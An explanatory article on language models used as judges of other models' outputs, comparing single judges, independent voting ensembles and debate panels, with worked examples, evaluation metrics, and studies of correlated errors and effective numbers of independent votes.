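# Debate panels and independent ensembles for judging outputs with language models

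## Judging with one model, several independent models, or a panel that talks

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the evaluation of other language models. To check whether a new model summarises documents better than the old one, a developer needs grades for hundreds or thousands of summaries. Human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference text, and they agree poorly with human opinion when many different texts would be acceptable. The developer therefore prompts a language model to grade the summaries. A model used this way is called a judge, and its output is called a verdict. Developers also use verdicts as a reward signal in training. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews the use of such judges in medicine, law, finance and education.

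A single judge tends to repeat its mistakes. It may prefer the longer of two answers, the one it reads first, or text it wrote itself. Researchers have therefore tried using several judges, which either vote without seeing one another's verdicts or read one another's reasons and revise their verdicts. Studies disagree about which method works better, and about whether either improves on one good judge.

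### What a judge returns

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, and it replies, "About eight minutes, because the Sun is roughly 150 million kilometres away." A judge receives the question, the reply and some instructions, and its verdict can take three forms.

A judge model asked to score a reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 might give it a 4 because it states the distance but leaves out the speed of light. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that this kind of score depends only on the instructions and the judge's own internal model of what a good output is.

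The judge's verdict can also be a preference. The judge reads a second reply, such as "Eight minutes and twenty seconds", and picks the better of the two or calls a tie. Because the order of the replies can affect the choice, evaluators commonly run the comparison twice with the replies swapped.

The verdict can also be "correct" or "incorrect". Here the judge often gets a reference answer, such as "8 minutes 20 seconds", and has to decide whether the reply agrees with it. Even in this easy case, someone has to decide whether "about eight minutes" is close enough. Yu also lists checklists, which break one large judgement into many small ones, such as whether the reply states a distance and whether that distance is right.

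The travel time of sunlight is a checkable task because anyone can compare the reply with the known figure. Whether the reply would satisfy a curious ten-year-old is an open-ended task, because quality there is a matter of degree or taste. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, reserves "open-ended" for questions without a unique correct answer. The length of the text does not decide which kind a task is, since a long free-form proof can still be plainly right or wrong.

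### Four procedures on one example

Take the correct/incorrect form, and assume that "correct" is the right verdict on the chatbot's reply.

With a single judge, one model reads the material once and returns one verdict. If it returns "incorrect" because of the missing twenty seconds, the final result is "incorrect".

In an independent ensemble, three judges, which may be different models or samples from one model, each assess the same material without seeing what the others wrote. An aggregation rule then combines their verdicts. If two judges return "correct" and one returns "incorrect", the reply passes under majority vote but fails under a unanimity rule. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses unanimity for database code, on the reasoning that a safety-first deployment should accept an output only when every judge agrees. Scores are usually averaged. Verga and colleagues averaged their 1-to-5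 scores because three judges often produced no clear majority.

A debate panel starts in the same way and then adds conversation:

1. Blind first verdicts. A, B and C judge separately, exactly as in the ensemble. Papers usually call this round 0.
2. Exchange. Each judge receives the others' verdicts and reasons. B now reads A's argument that "about" covers twenty seconds, and A and C read B's objection.
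3. Revision. Each judge keeps its verdict or changes it. B may come round to "correct". It can also go the other way, with A and C giving in to B.
4. Stopping. The exchange and revision repeat until the judges agree or until they reach a maximum number of rounds.
5. Final vote. If they still disagree, the panel takes a majority vote, or the mean if the verdicts are scores.

In the revision step, the correction rate is the share of wrong judges who become right after a round of discussion, and the subversion rate is the share of right judges who become wrong. Which rate matters more depends on how many judges were right at first. If 80 of 100 first verdicts are right, a correction rate of 30 per cent corrects 6 of the 20 wrong verdicts, and a subversion rate of 10 per cent makes 8 of the 80 right verdicts wrong.

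Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, follow these five steps almost exactly. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) do the same in *SLMJury*, which tests 16 small models as judges. Their debates use three judges and run for at most five rounds after the blind one. The judges must reflect on their own reasoning, criticise their peers' reasoning, and then refine the verdict. Other studies change a step. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, use two judges, one told to be strict and the other to be lenient, run four rounds of revision, and average the last scores. Stopping rules also vary. Hu and colleagues also propose stopping once a statistical model of the judges' accuracy stops changing between rounds, and *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a sequential test that the statistician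 Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

A meta-judge is a further model that reads the separate verdicts of A, B and C, with their reasons, and gives the final verdict. The three judges never see one another's work, so there is no debate, and the meta-judge replaces a majority vote. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. In "Select" the meta-judge picks one of the existing verdicts, and in "Conclude" it writes its own. In both versions a lone dissenter with a good reason can win, which is impossible under a majority vote. But the meta-judge can also make mistakes. Ma and colleagues shuffled the order of the verdicts in case it favoured a position in the list.

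### Advocate debate is something else

The word "debate" also refers to advocate debate, in which models argue assigned sides and a separate judge decides. For the sunlight reply, one model must defend "correct" and another "incorrect", and the judge reads their exchange before deciding. The debater's prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) follows this design. It specifies the side the model must defend, states that an opponent will defend the alternative, and keeps the model's private reasoning hidden from the judge.

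Advocate debate also has a different purpose. Qian describes it as a tool for oversight, in which competing arguments help a judge assess an answer that it might be unable to produce or verify alone. Each member of a debate panel has its own verdict and can change it, whereas the experimenter assigns each advocate a side. Results for advocate debate, good or bad, are therefore poor evidence about debate panels.

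The designs can be combined, for example by having an independent ensemble judge an advocate debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a GPT-4-Turbo judge gave several verdicts on the same debate, and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Some designs fall in between. In CourtEval, which Yu describes, a grader gives a first score, a critic attacks it, a defender argues for the original text, and the grader then revises the score. Ma and colleagues' own debate pairs one judge with a critic whose prompt encourages disagreement, and the first judge makes the final decision without a vote.

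### Where judge panels came from

Researchers began replacing the single judge with several within about a year of the single judge becoming common. Li, Patel and Du (July 2023) proposed both main approaches in *PRD*, drawing on research on students marking each other's work. In "peer rank", models compare pairs of answers separately, and a model's vote counts for more the better its own answers do against the others. In "peer discussion", two models write separate reviews and then talk for a fixed number of turns.

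*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) appeared a month later and used a group of debating referees. Later work cites it as the usual template for a debate panel. All the referees in a group run on the same underlying model, and their prompts give them different personas for variety. By default two referees speak in turn, so the second reads the first's response before giving a verdict, and there is no blind first round. In a second version the referees speak simultaneously, and a third adds a model that summarises each round for everyone. Chan and colleagues reported that ChatEval agreed more closely with human raters than a single judge did.

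Verga and colleagues at Cohere introduced the best-known independent panel in April 2024. They replaced GPT-4, then the default judge, with three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). Their main worry was that a judge favours output from its own model family. Running all three models also cost a seventh to an eighth as much as running one GPT-4 Turbo judge.

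### How studies measure a judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match an answer key, so a judge that matches the key on 170 of 200 items has an accuracy of 85 per cent. For checkable tasks, a program can often supply the key. In Laddha and colleagues' study, software compared each solution's final answer with the known one. For preferences, the key is usually a human choice, and people often disagree. On the question-answering benchmark that Chan and colleagues used, three human annotators matched their own majority verdict only 71.7 per cent of the time on average, so a model's 60 per cent there is 11.7 percentage points below the human average.

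Scores need other measures. Spearman correlation replaces the scores with ranks and asks whether judge and humans put the items in the same order. It runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Root mean squared error, or RMSE, measures distance instead. Take the gap between the judge's score and the human score on each item, square the gaps, average them, and take the square root:

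RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (judge's score − human score)² )

A lower RMSE is better. If humans give three essays 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the Spearman correlation is a perfect 1 but the RMSE is 1 point. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told a single judge to be strict with Korean student essays. Averaged over six models, its RMSE rose from 0.644 to 0.973 on a five-point scale, while its Spearman correlation hardly changed (0.504 to 0.499). The strict judge would therefore be much worse at awarding marks, though it could still choose the best essays nearly as well.

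Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories after removing the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each category. Suppose humans mark 90 per cent of replies correct and a judge marks every reply correct. They agree 90 per cent of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90 per cent, so kappa is 0. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, but note that opinions on these thresholds vary. Laddha and colleagues report a similar case, in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, sorted chatbot conversations into good and not good. It agreed with two much larger reference models 70 per cent of the time, but its kappa was 0.016.

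### Answering a question and judging an answer

In much of the research on debate between language models, the models answer questions, usually in mathematics or general knowledge, then read each other's answers and try again. Judging is a different task, in which models evaluate an answer that someone else has already produced.

Results from debate on problem solving may not apply to judging. A model that solves a maths problem writes out steps, and a peer can point to the step that fails, but a judge may give only a one-word verdict. Laddha and colleagues suggest that correct/incorrect verdicts give judges little of substance to exchange, so a judge that was right can adopt another judge's confident wrong verdict during the criticism step. This is their interpretation of a poor result for debate, and they did not test it separately, but it fits the structure of the task.

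*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) makes a small direct comparison of voting and debate, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. Six are answering tasks, and one asks which of two chatbot responses people preferred. With Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, a plain vote beat full debate (every copy reads every other) on five of the six answering benchmarks, whatever the number of rounds. On the preference benchmark, debate scored 52 to 53 per cent and the vote just under 50. These scores are all close to chance, so they are weak evidence for having judges debate. The average over all seven benchmarks mostly reflects performance on answering tasks rather than judging.

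Skill at one form of judging does not always carry over to another. Of the 16 judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, Phi-4 was the most accurate at correct/incorrect verdicts but ranked only ninth at scoring conversations.

### What a debate has to beat

A debate that ends in a vote gets the benefit of voting whether or not the discussion helped. Three judges with different blind spots will often outvote a mistake that one of them would have made alone. Measuring what the discussion added requires comparing the final vote with the same judges' vote before they talked.

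In Choi and colleagues' averages, whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. The best form of debate among five copies of Llama 3.1-8B scored 69.9 per cent, about 8 points more than a single copy, which scored 62.0. But a simple majority vote on the five copies' first answers scored 72.4, 2.5 points more than the debate.

Many papers compare a debating panel with a single judge, which is an easier test than comparing it with a vote of independent judges. Chan and colleagues compare ChatEval mainly with one judge. Its default turn-taking version has no independent vote to use as a baseline, because the second referee reads the first referee's response before giving its own. Hu and colleagues do compare debate with the initial majority vote. A fair comparison also needs the same models and prompts on both sides, and ideally the same compute budget, because several rounds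 of debate use far more compute than one round of voting.

A single judge is still a useful comparison for a panel, provided it is a good judge with a good prompt. In one of Verga and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.627 against the panel's 0.763, but its kappa rose to 0.725 when they told it not to "overthink". Most of the panel's lead on that test therefore came from the wording of GPT-4's prompt. Beating an average judge is also weak evidence for a panel, because Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the best single judge matched or beat a vote of nine.

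## Shared errors and the effective number of independent votes

A majority vote corrects a judge's mistake only when most of the other judges avoid it. If judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, adding more judges changes little. Kohli measured this effect and found that nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem about majority votes between two options, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters err independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows.

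If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With nine such judges, at least five are right 90.1 per cent of the time.

Majority voting amplifies the typical judge's tendency, so adding independent judges lowers accuracy when each is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 26.7 per cent.

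Both effects can occur in one panel. Suppose that each judge has an 80 per cent chance of being right on 800 of 1,000 items, but only a 30 per cent chance on the other 200, perhaps because those replies contain a fluent but false argument. Every judge still averages 70 per cent. But a majority of nine is right on 98 per cent of the 800 and 10 per cent of the 200, which makes 80.4 per cent overall instead of 90.1. As more judges are added, the overall figure approaches 80 per cent, because the majority ends up right on all of the 800 and wrong on all of the 200.

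### From correlation to a number of votes

The correlation between two judges' errors measures how far they share them. Each judge gets a list with a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, and the correlation is calculated between the two lists. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same items. If two judges are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 items, they would both be wrong on about 90 if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.391, they would both be wrong on about 172.

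Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of votes with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965), who wanted to know how much a survey loses when its respondents resemble one another:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the mean correlation over all pairs. If every judge's error has variance σ², the average error of k correlated judges has variance (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ̄), and the average error of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula for n_eff.

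For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k shows what happens as the panel grows:

n_eff = 1 / (1/k + (1 − 1/k) × φ̄)

As k increases, 1/k approaches zero and n_eff approaches 1/φ̄, here 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five such judges give 1.95 effective votes, and a hundred would give 2.52. Exceeding this limit requires judges whose errors correlate less with those of the judges already on the panel.

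The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces the variance of the judges' errors. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how good the judges are and how much they differ in skill. A panel with an effective number of two can therefore be more or less accurate than its best member, and both have happened.

### Kohli's panel of nine

The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Most of their work was natural language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence is "A man carries a guitar onto a stage" and the second is "A man is about to perform", reasonable people will disagree about the label. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened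 between two observations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used their most common label as the correct answer.

Because this task involves classifying sentence pairs rather than judging a chatbot's output, Kohli added 1,000 items from RewardBench. In each item, the judge chooses the better of two replies, and the benchmark labels which one is better.

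| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy (%) | Best judge (%) | Predicted for independent judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The last column comes from a simulation. Kohli estimated each judge's pattern of errors separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, drew the nine votes independently from those patterns 10,000 times per item, and took the majority each time. The real panel scored 22 points below the simulated one on MNLI and about 7 points below it on RewardBench. Shared difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8 per cent of the MNLI gap. However, an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model, and this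 method would count that kind of difficulty as correlation between judges.

Unanimity was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9 per cent of them, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be right on about 99.98 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though not always with the same wrong label, and fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On about half of the 51, the judges' most common mistake was to label as a contradiction something most people did not.

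Changing the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the sampling left the effective number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised its accuracy.

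Kohli then replaced the majority vote with more elaborate rules. The 1979 Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone and discounts the votes accordingly. It lost 1.3 points on MNLI and gained 0.8 on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires an answer key, never changed the result by more than 0.2 points. A third rule set the weights from the correlations between judges to limit the effect of shared errors. It raised RewardBench from 92.7 to 94.1 per cent but lowered AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2. The best judge beat all of these rules on every dataset except MNLI. Kohli did not try rules such as a minority veto, which accept more errors of one kind to avoid another.

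### Whether the best judge really beats the panel

On MNLI, Kohli's panel beat the best judge by two items in a thousand, but a fixed arbitrary rule decided 11 tied items. The panel clearly lost to the best judge on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench.

Earlier work seems to point the other way, since Verga and colleagues recommended a panel of three small models over a single large judge. Kohli attributes the difference to their comparing the panel with the average judge, but their tables list every judge separately, and the panel often beats the best one. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.763, while that of its best member, Claude 3 Haiku, was 0.749. The panel led Command R by 0.906 to 0.902 on TriviaQA and lost to Haiku by 0.867 to 0.873 on HotpotQA. The judges also ranked chatbots, and the panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917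 with the public ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous replies, compared with 0.883 for the best single judge. The panel's leads in question answering are tiny, but they do not fit a general rule that the best single judge beats a panel.

Two larger studies from 2026 also disagree with each other. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the inference experiment with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The effective number of independent votes barely changed, at 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. On 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items, all 32 judges disagreed with the human majority. The full panel beat the best single judge only on SNLI.

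In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had a clearer success with voting. They used seven models with three prompts each as 21 judges of whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or left it open. Across 12,726 products, the judges' mean error correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective independent votes. The panel still scored 95.2 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for the best single judge.

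| Study and task | Average judge (%) | Best judge (%) | Whole panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI, 9 judges | 67.5 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Li and colleagues, MNLI, 32 judges | 66.0 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| Li and colleagues, SNLI, 32 judges | 81.2 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| Li and colleagues, AlphaNLI, 32 judges | 90.6 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product attributes, 21 judges | 88.0 | 92.1 | 95.2 |

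The Amazon result may overstate the panel's lead because the panel's own votes helped determine the answer key. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review whenever the panel agreed with it, which happened for 88.9 per cent of products, so the panel could not be marked wrong on those products. Experts decided only the remaining cases. An expert audited 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong, from which the team estimated that about 2 per cent of all the final labels are errors. The panel's answers were counted as correct in those cases, and its lead over the best judge is only 3 points.

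In every row of the table, the panel beats the average judge by 2 to 7 points. This matters because nobody can identify the best judge without labelled data, and accuracy on one task is an unreliable guide to accuracy on another. Grok 4.6 was the least accurate of Li and colleagues' 32 judges on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI. A vote is therefore a reasonable protection against picking a bad judge when there are no labels for the task. A developer who has labels can pick a good judge, although a small sample only separates judges whose accuracy differs a lot. For example, if a judge is right 80 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 items has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

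Labels can also be used to choose a small panel, and in Li and colleagues' data this worked better than choosing one judge. The five most accurate judges, voting together, scored 73.3 per cent on MNLI, 86.9 on SNLI and 93.8 on AlphaNLI, while the best single judge scored 72.0, 85.3 and 93.5. The full panel did worse than these five on all three datasets because it also counted the votes of much weaker models. Luck slightly raises the scores of both the five and the best single judge, because the same items were used to choose and score them.

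Voting among models of unequal strength rarely beats the strongest one. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) had groups of three models answer questions by majority vote. The vote beat the group's strongest member in 9.95 per cent of groups on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and in 4.68 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Kim's models were answering questions rather than judging outputs, but Laddha and colleagues likewise found almost no gain from three-judge votes among small judges.

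### Ambiguous items and faulty answer keys

Kohli's study and the one by Li and colleagues both use inference items that people find hard to label. At least 80 per cent of annotators agreed on a label for only 179 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items. If 51 people choose "neutral" and 49 choose "entailment", a judge that picks "entailment" counts as wrong, and several judges that do so count as sharing an error.

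Some of the measured correlation is certainly of this kind. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. Faulty answer keys have the same effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option. Six of those seven questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

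But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. Kohli's nine judges amounted to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where people largely agreed. The effective number was lowest of the four datasets on RewardBench, where every item has a definite answer. Scarinci and colleagues found 2.6 votes for product attributes, and Li and colleagues found 1.7 votes from a panel of 32 on comments that people had rated for toxicity. An effective number of two or three recurs across quite different classification tasks.

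The loss of accuracy from correlated errors carries over less well to other tasks. A panel that is already right 93 per cent of the time has little room to improve, and on RewardBench the shortfall was a third of that on MNLI. None of these studies computed effective votes for judges that grade essays or write critiques, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ for those tasks.

Where people disagree for good reasons, a developer may want the judges to split roughly as people do rather than agree on a single correct label. If 60 per cent of people find a comment toxic, about 60 per cent of the judges should call it toxic. Li and colleagues' 32 judges reproduced the human split about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. They estimate that another 32 similar judges would add the equivalent of at most about 0.1 of a person.

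### Where the shared errors come from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the causes of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. Most of its data are multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, so it mainly covers answering questions rather than judging outputs. When two models both got a question wrong on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

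A regression on the characteristics of each pair of models explained some of the agreement in their errors. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 points and a shared base architecture by about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, while each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added more than 5. Accurate models therefore make similar errors even when they come from different companies. One possible explanation, which the study does not test, is that strong models mostly err on questions with a very tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

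This makes it hard to get independent votes by using models from several companies. In Kohli's panel, the mean error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent votes fell to 1.93. Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels that drew at most one judge from each family, and found a negligible difference on MNLI and a small one on the other two datasets.

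Scarinci and colleagues recommend mixing families, but their results are compatible with Kohli's finding that different brands still make many of the same mistakes. Three families with one prompt each averaged 91.8 per cent, and one family with three prompts averaged 89.9. Each family was represented by a single model, so the comparison shows only that three different models are better than one model asked in three ways.

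A judge's developer does matter when the judge grades models from that same developer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges on panels that compare two replies favoured their own family in all four families tested. A panel with two judges from one developer can therefore favour that developer's models. Verga and colleagues' panel had one judge from each of three developers. The gap between its scores and human scores varied less from model to model than any single judge's did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

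### Correcting for shared errors

If many judges favour long answers, an average of their scores will too. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove such a shared preference without human labels. They treat each judge's score as a mixture of true quality, other hidden influences that affect many judges (length, for example) and noise. An algorithm uses the correlations among the scores to separate links between particular judges from influences shared across the panel. It then assumes that the strongest shared influence is quality and combines the scores accordingly. A variant for yes/no and preference verdicts sorts the judges into three groups and analyses how the verdicts of all three vary together.

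The method assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If length influences them more, the algorithm will treat length as quality, although a small set of human ratings can guard against this.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets, using between 11 and 20 small judges with up to 14 billion parameters. CARE's largest reduction in error relative to majority vote was 26.8 per cent, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored chatbot replies. Simple averaging, a more natural rule for scores, also did much better than majority vote there, and CARE improved on averaging by about 9 per cent. On preferences between summaries, CARE's variant for preferences was right 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 for majority vote and 71.8 for the best older method. But the two versions of CARE succeeded on different datasets. On a set of preferences from Reddit,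 one scored 69.5 per cent, while the other scored 54.3, worse than majority vote. The main results also leave out the best single judge.

Kohli argues, without testing CARE, that such methods can achieve little because correlated judges have too little information to combine. The two positions are compatible if judges share two kinds of error. A preference for longer outputs shows up across thousands of items, so an algorithm can estimate and subtract it. But if every judge misreads the same sentence, nothing in the scores would reveal the mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) face a related limit in *UDA*. They train a small network to pull each judge towards the panel's consensus, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They concede that if most judges share a bias, the consensus contains it and their method may reinforce it.

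The alternative is to choose judges whose errors differ. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) build a group one model at a time, using labelled data to find the model that adds the most new information about the correct answer. With the same number of model calls, this method beat the other selection methods they tested on two question-answering datasets and one film-review dataset. They also show that when models' errors are correlated, the group's error rate cannot fall below a certain minimum, however many models are added.

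Selecting judges for disagreement alone is risky, because bad judges disagree a lot. In Kim's data, a standard measure of diversity correlated with low average accuracy at 0.967 or higher on every benchmark.

Li and colleagues kept accuracy as a condition. They computed the result of every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, and the panel of the most accurate judges was not the best in any of their datasets. On SNLI, they replaced the judges ranked first and fourth, which had mostly duplicated the other three, with those ranked 30th and last, and the five-judge panel's accuracy rose by 0.25 points. When they chose up to two replacements purely for accuracy, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 2.7 points across the datasets.

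These gains are probably too high, since the authors chose and scored the panels on the same items. They later replaced six of the 32 judges and repeated the search on the complete inference datasets, this time looking for the most varied panel that was still more accurate than the top judges. That panel was more accurate by 0.03 to 0.26 points.

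## Whether discussion can be more accurate than a vote in theory

A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges share. A discussion might, because a judge who notices the error can explain it to the others. Two papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether discussion improves accuracy. Choi and colleagues prove that debate does not change each participant's expected accuracy, so any gain must come from voting. Hu and colleagues prove that debate gives a more accurate result than the initial majority vote. The two groups make different assumptions about what a participant learns from a peer's message.

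### Debate as counting other participants' answers

Choi and colleagues treat a peer's message as one more vote. They represent a participant's belief by a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. Suppose the right verdict is "correct" and a judge's numbers are 7 for "correct" and 3 for "incorrect". The judge then returns the right verdict with probability 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7. Numbers of 70 and 30 would give the same probability but represent a firmer belief, which one more vote would hardly change.

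Formally, the numbers are the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. Before each answer, the participant draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws its answer from that set. Averaged over those draws, the chance of answer k is

P(answer k) = α_k / (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_K)

After reading its peers, the participant adds their votes to its own numbers:

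new α_k = old α_k + number of peers who gave answer k

Now let the judge with 7 and 3 read one peer whose belief in the right verdict is also 0.7. With probability 0.7 the peer is right, and the judge moves to 8 and 3, a belief of 8/11 or 0.727. With probability 0.3 the peer is wrong, and the judge moves to 7 and 4, a belief of 7/11 or 0.636. The expected belief after the exchange is

0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 7.7/11 = 0.7

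In the paper, participants also count their own previous answer, which leaves the result at 0.7.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The classic example is the share of red balls in Pólya's urn, where someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red can drift a long way in a single urn, but its average over many urns stays the same. Under this model, some debates end with everybody more confident of the right answer and others with everybody more confident of a wrong one, and these changes cancel out on average.

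The theorem requires that, before each round, a participant's belief in the correct answer equal the average belief of everyone whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition, as does a participant that only rereads its own answers. The condition can fail for three copies arranged in a line, because the middle copy reads two neighbours and each end copy reads one. It can also fail for a panel of different models, where a weak judge can gain from reading stronger ones while they lose from reading it. Even then, the panel's combined belief is a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all beliefs are equally firm.

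The theorem concerns each participant's belief, and the final vote can become less accurate even when those beliefs stay the same on average. Five independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach a correct majority 83.7 per cent of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same verdict on every item without changing their average accuracy, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, because five identical votes carry no more information than one.

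Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote taken before any discussion becomes almost certain to find the right answer as the number of participants grows, provided that the right answer is each participant's single most likely answer. Its probability can be below one half. For example, a large enough vote will almost certainly succeed if each participant picks the right answer 30 per cent of the time and each of four wrong answers 17.5 per cent of the time. But the result holds only if participants draw their answers independently from the same belief.

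### Choi and colleagues' experiments

As with Llama 3.1-8B, a vote of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, beat every form of debate on average across the seven benchmarks. The vote scored 76.9 per cent and the best form of debate scored 73.8.

| Benchmark (number of items) | One copy (%) | Vote of five (%) | Best debate on average: all read all, two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
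| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (300) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| MMLU, professional medicine (272) | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| MMLU, formal logic (126) | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| HellaSwag, sentence completion (300) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| HH-RLHF, preferences (300) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 |

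The vote's lead with Qwen comes entirely from the 100 arithmetic questions. Without them, debate averages 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2. Longer debates did worse, averaging 71.1 per cent after three rounds and 70.5 after five. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored almost the same on the two benchmarks tested. On professional medicine, copies with different personas scored slightly higher by debating (84.2 per cent) than by voting (82.4).

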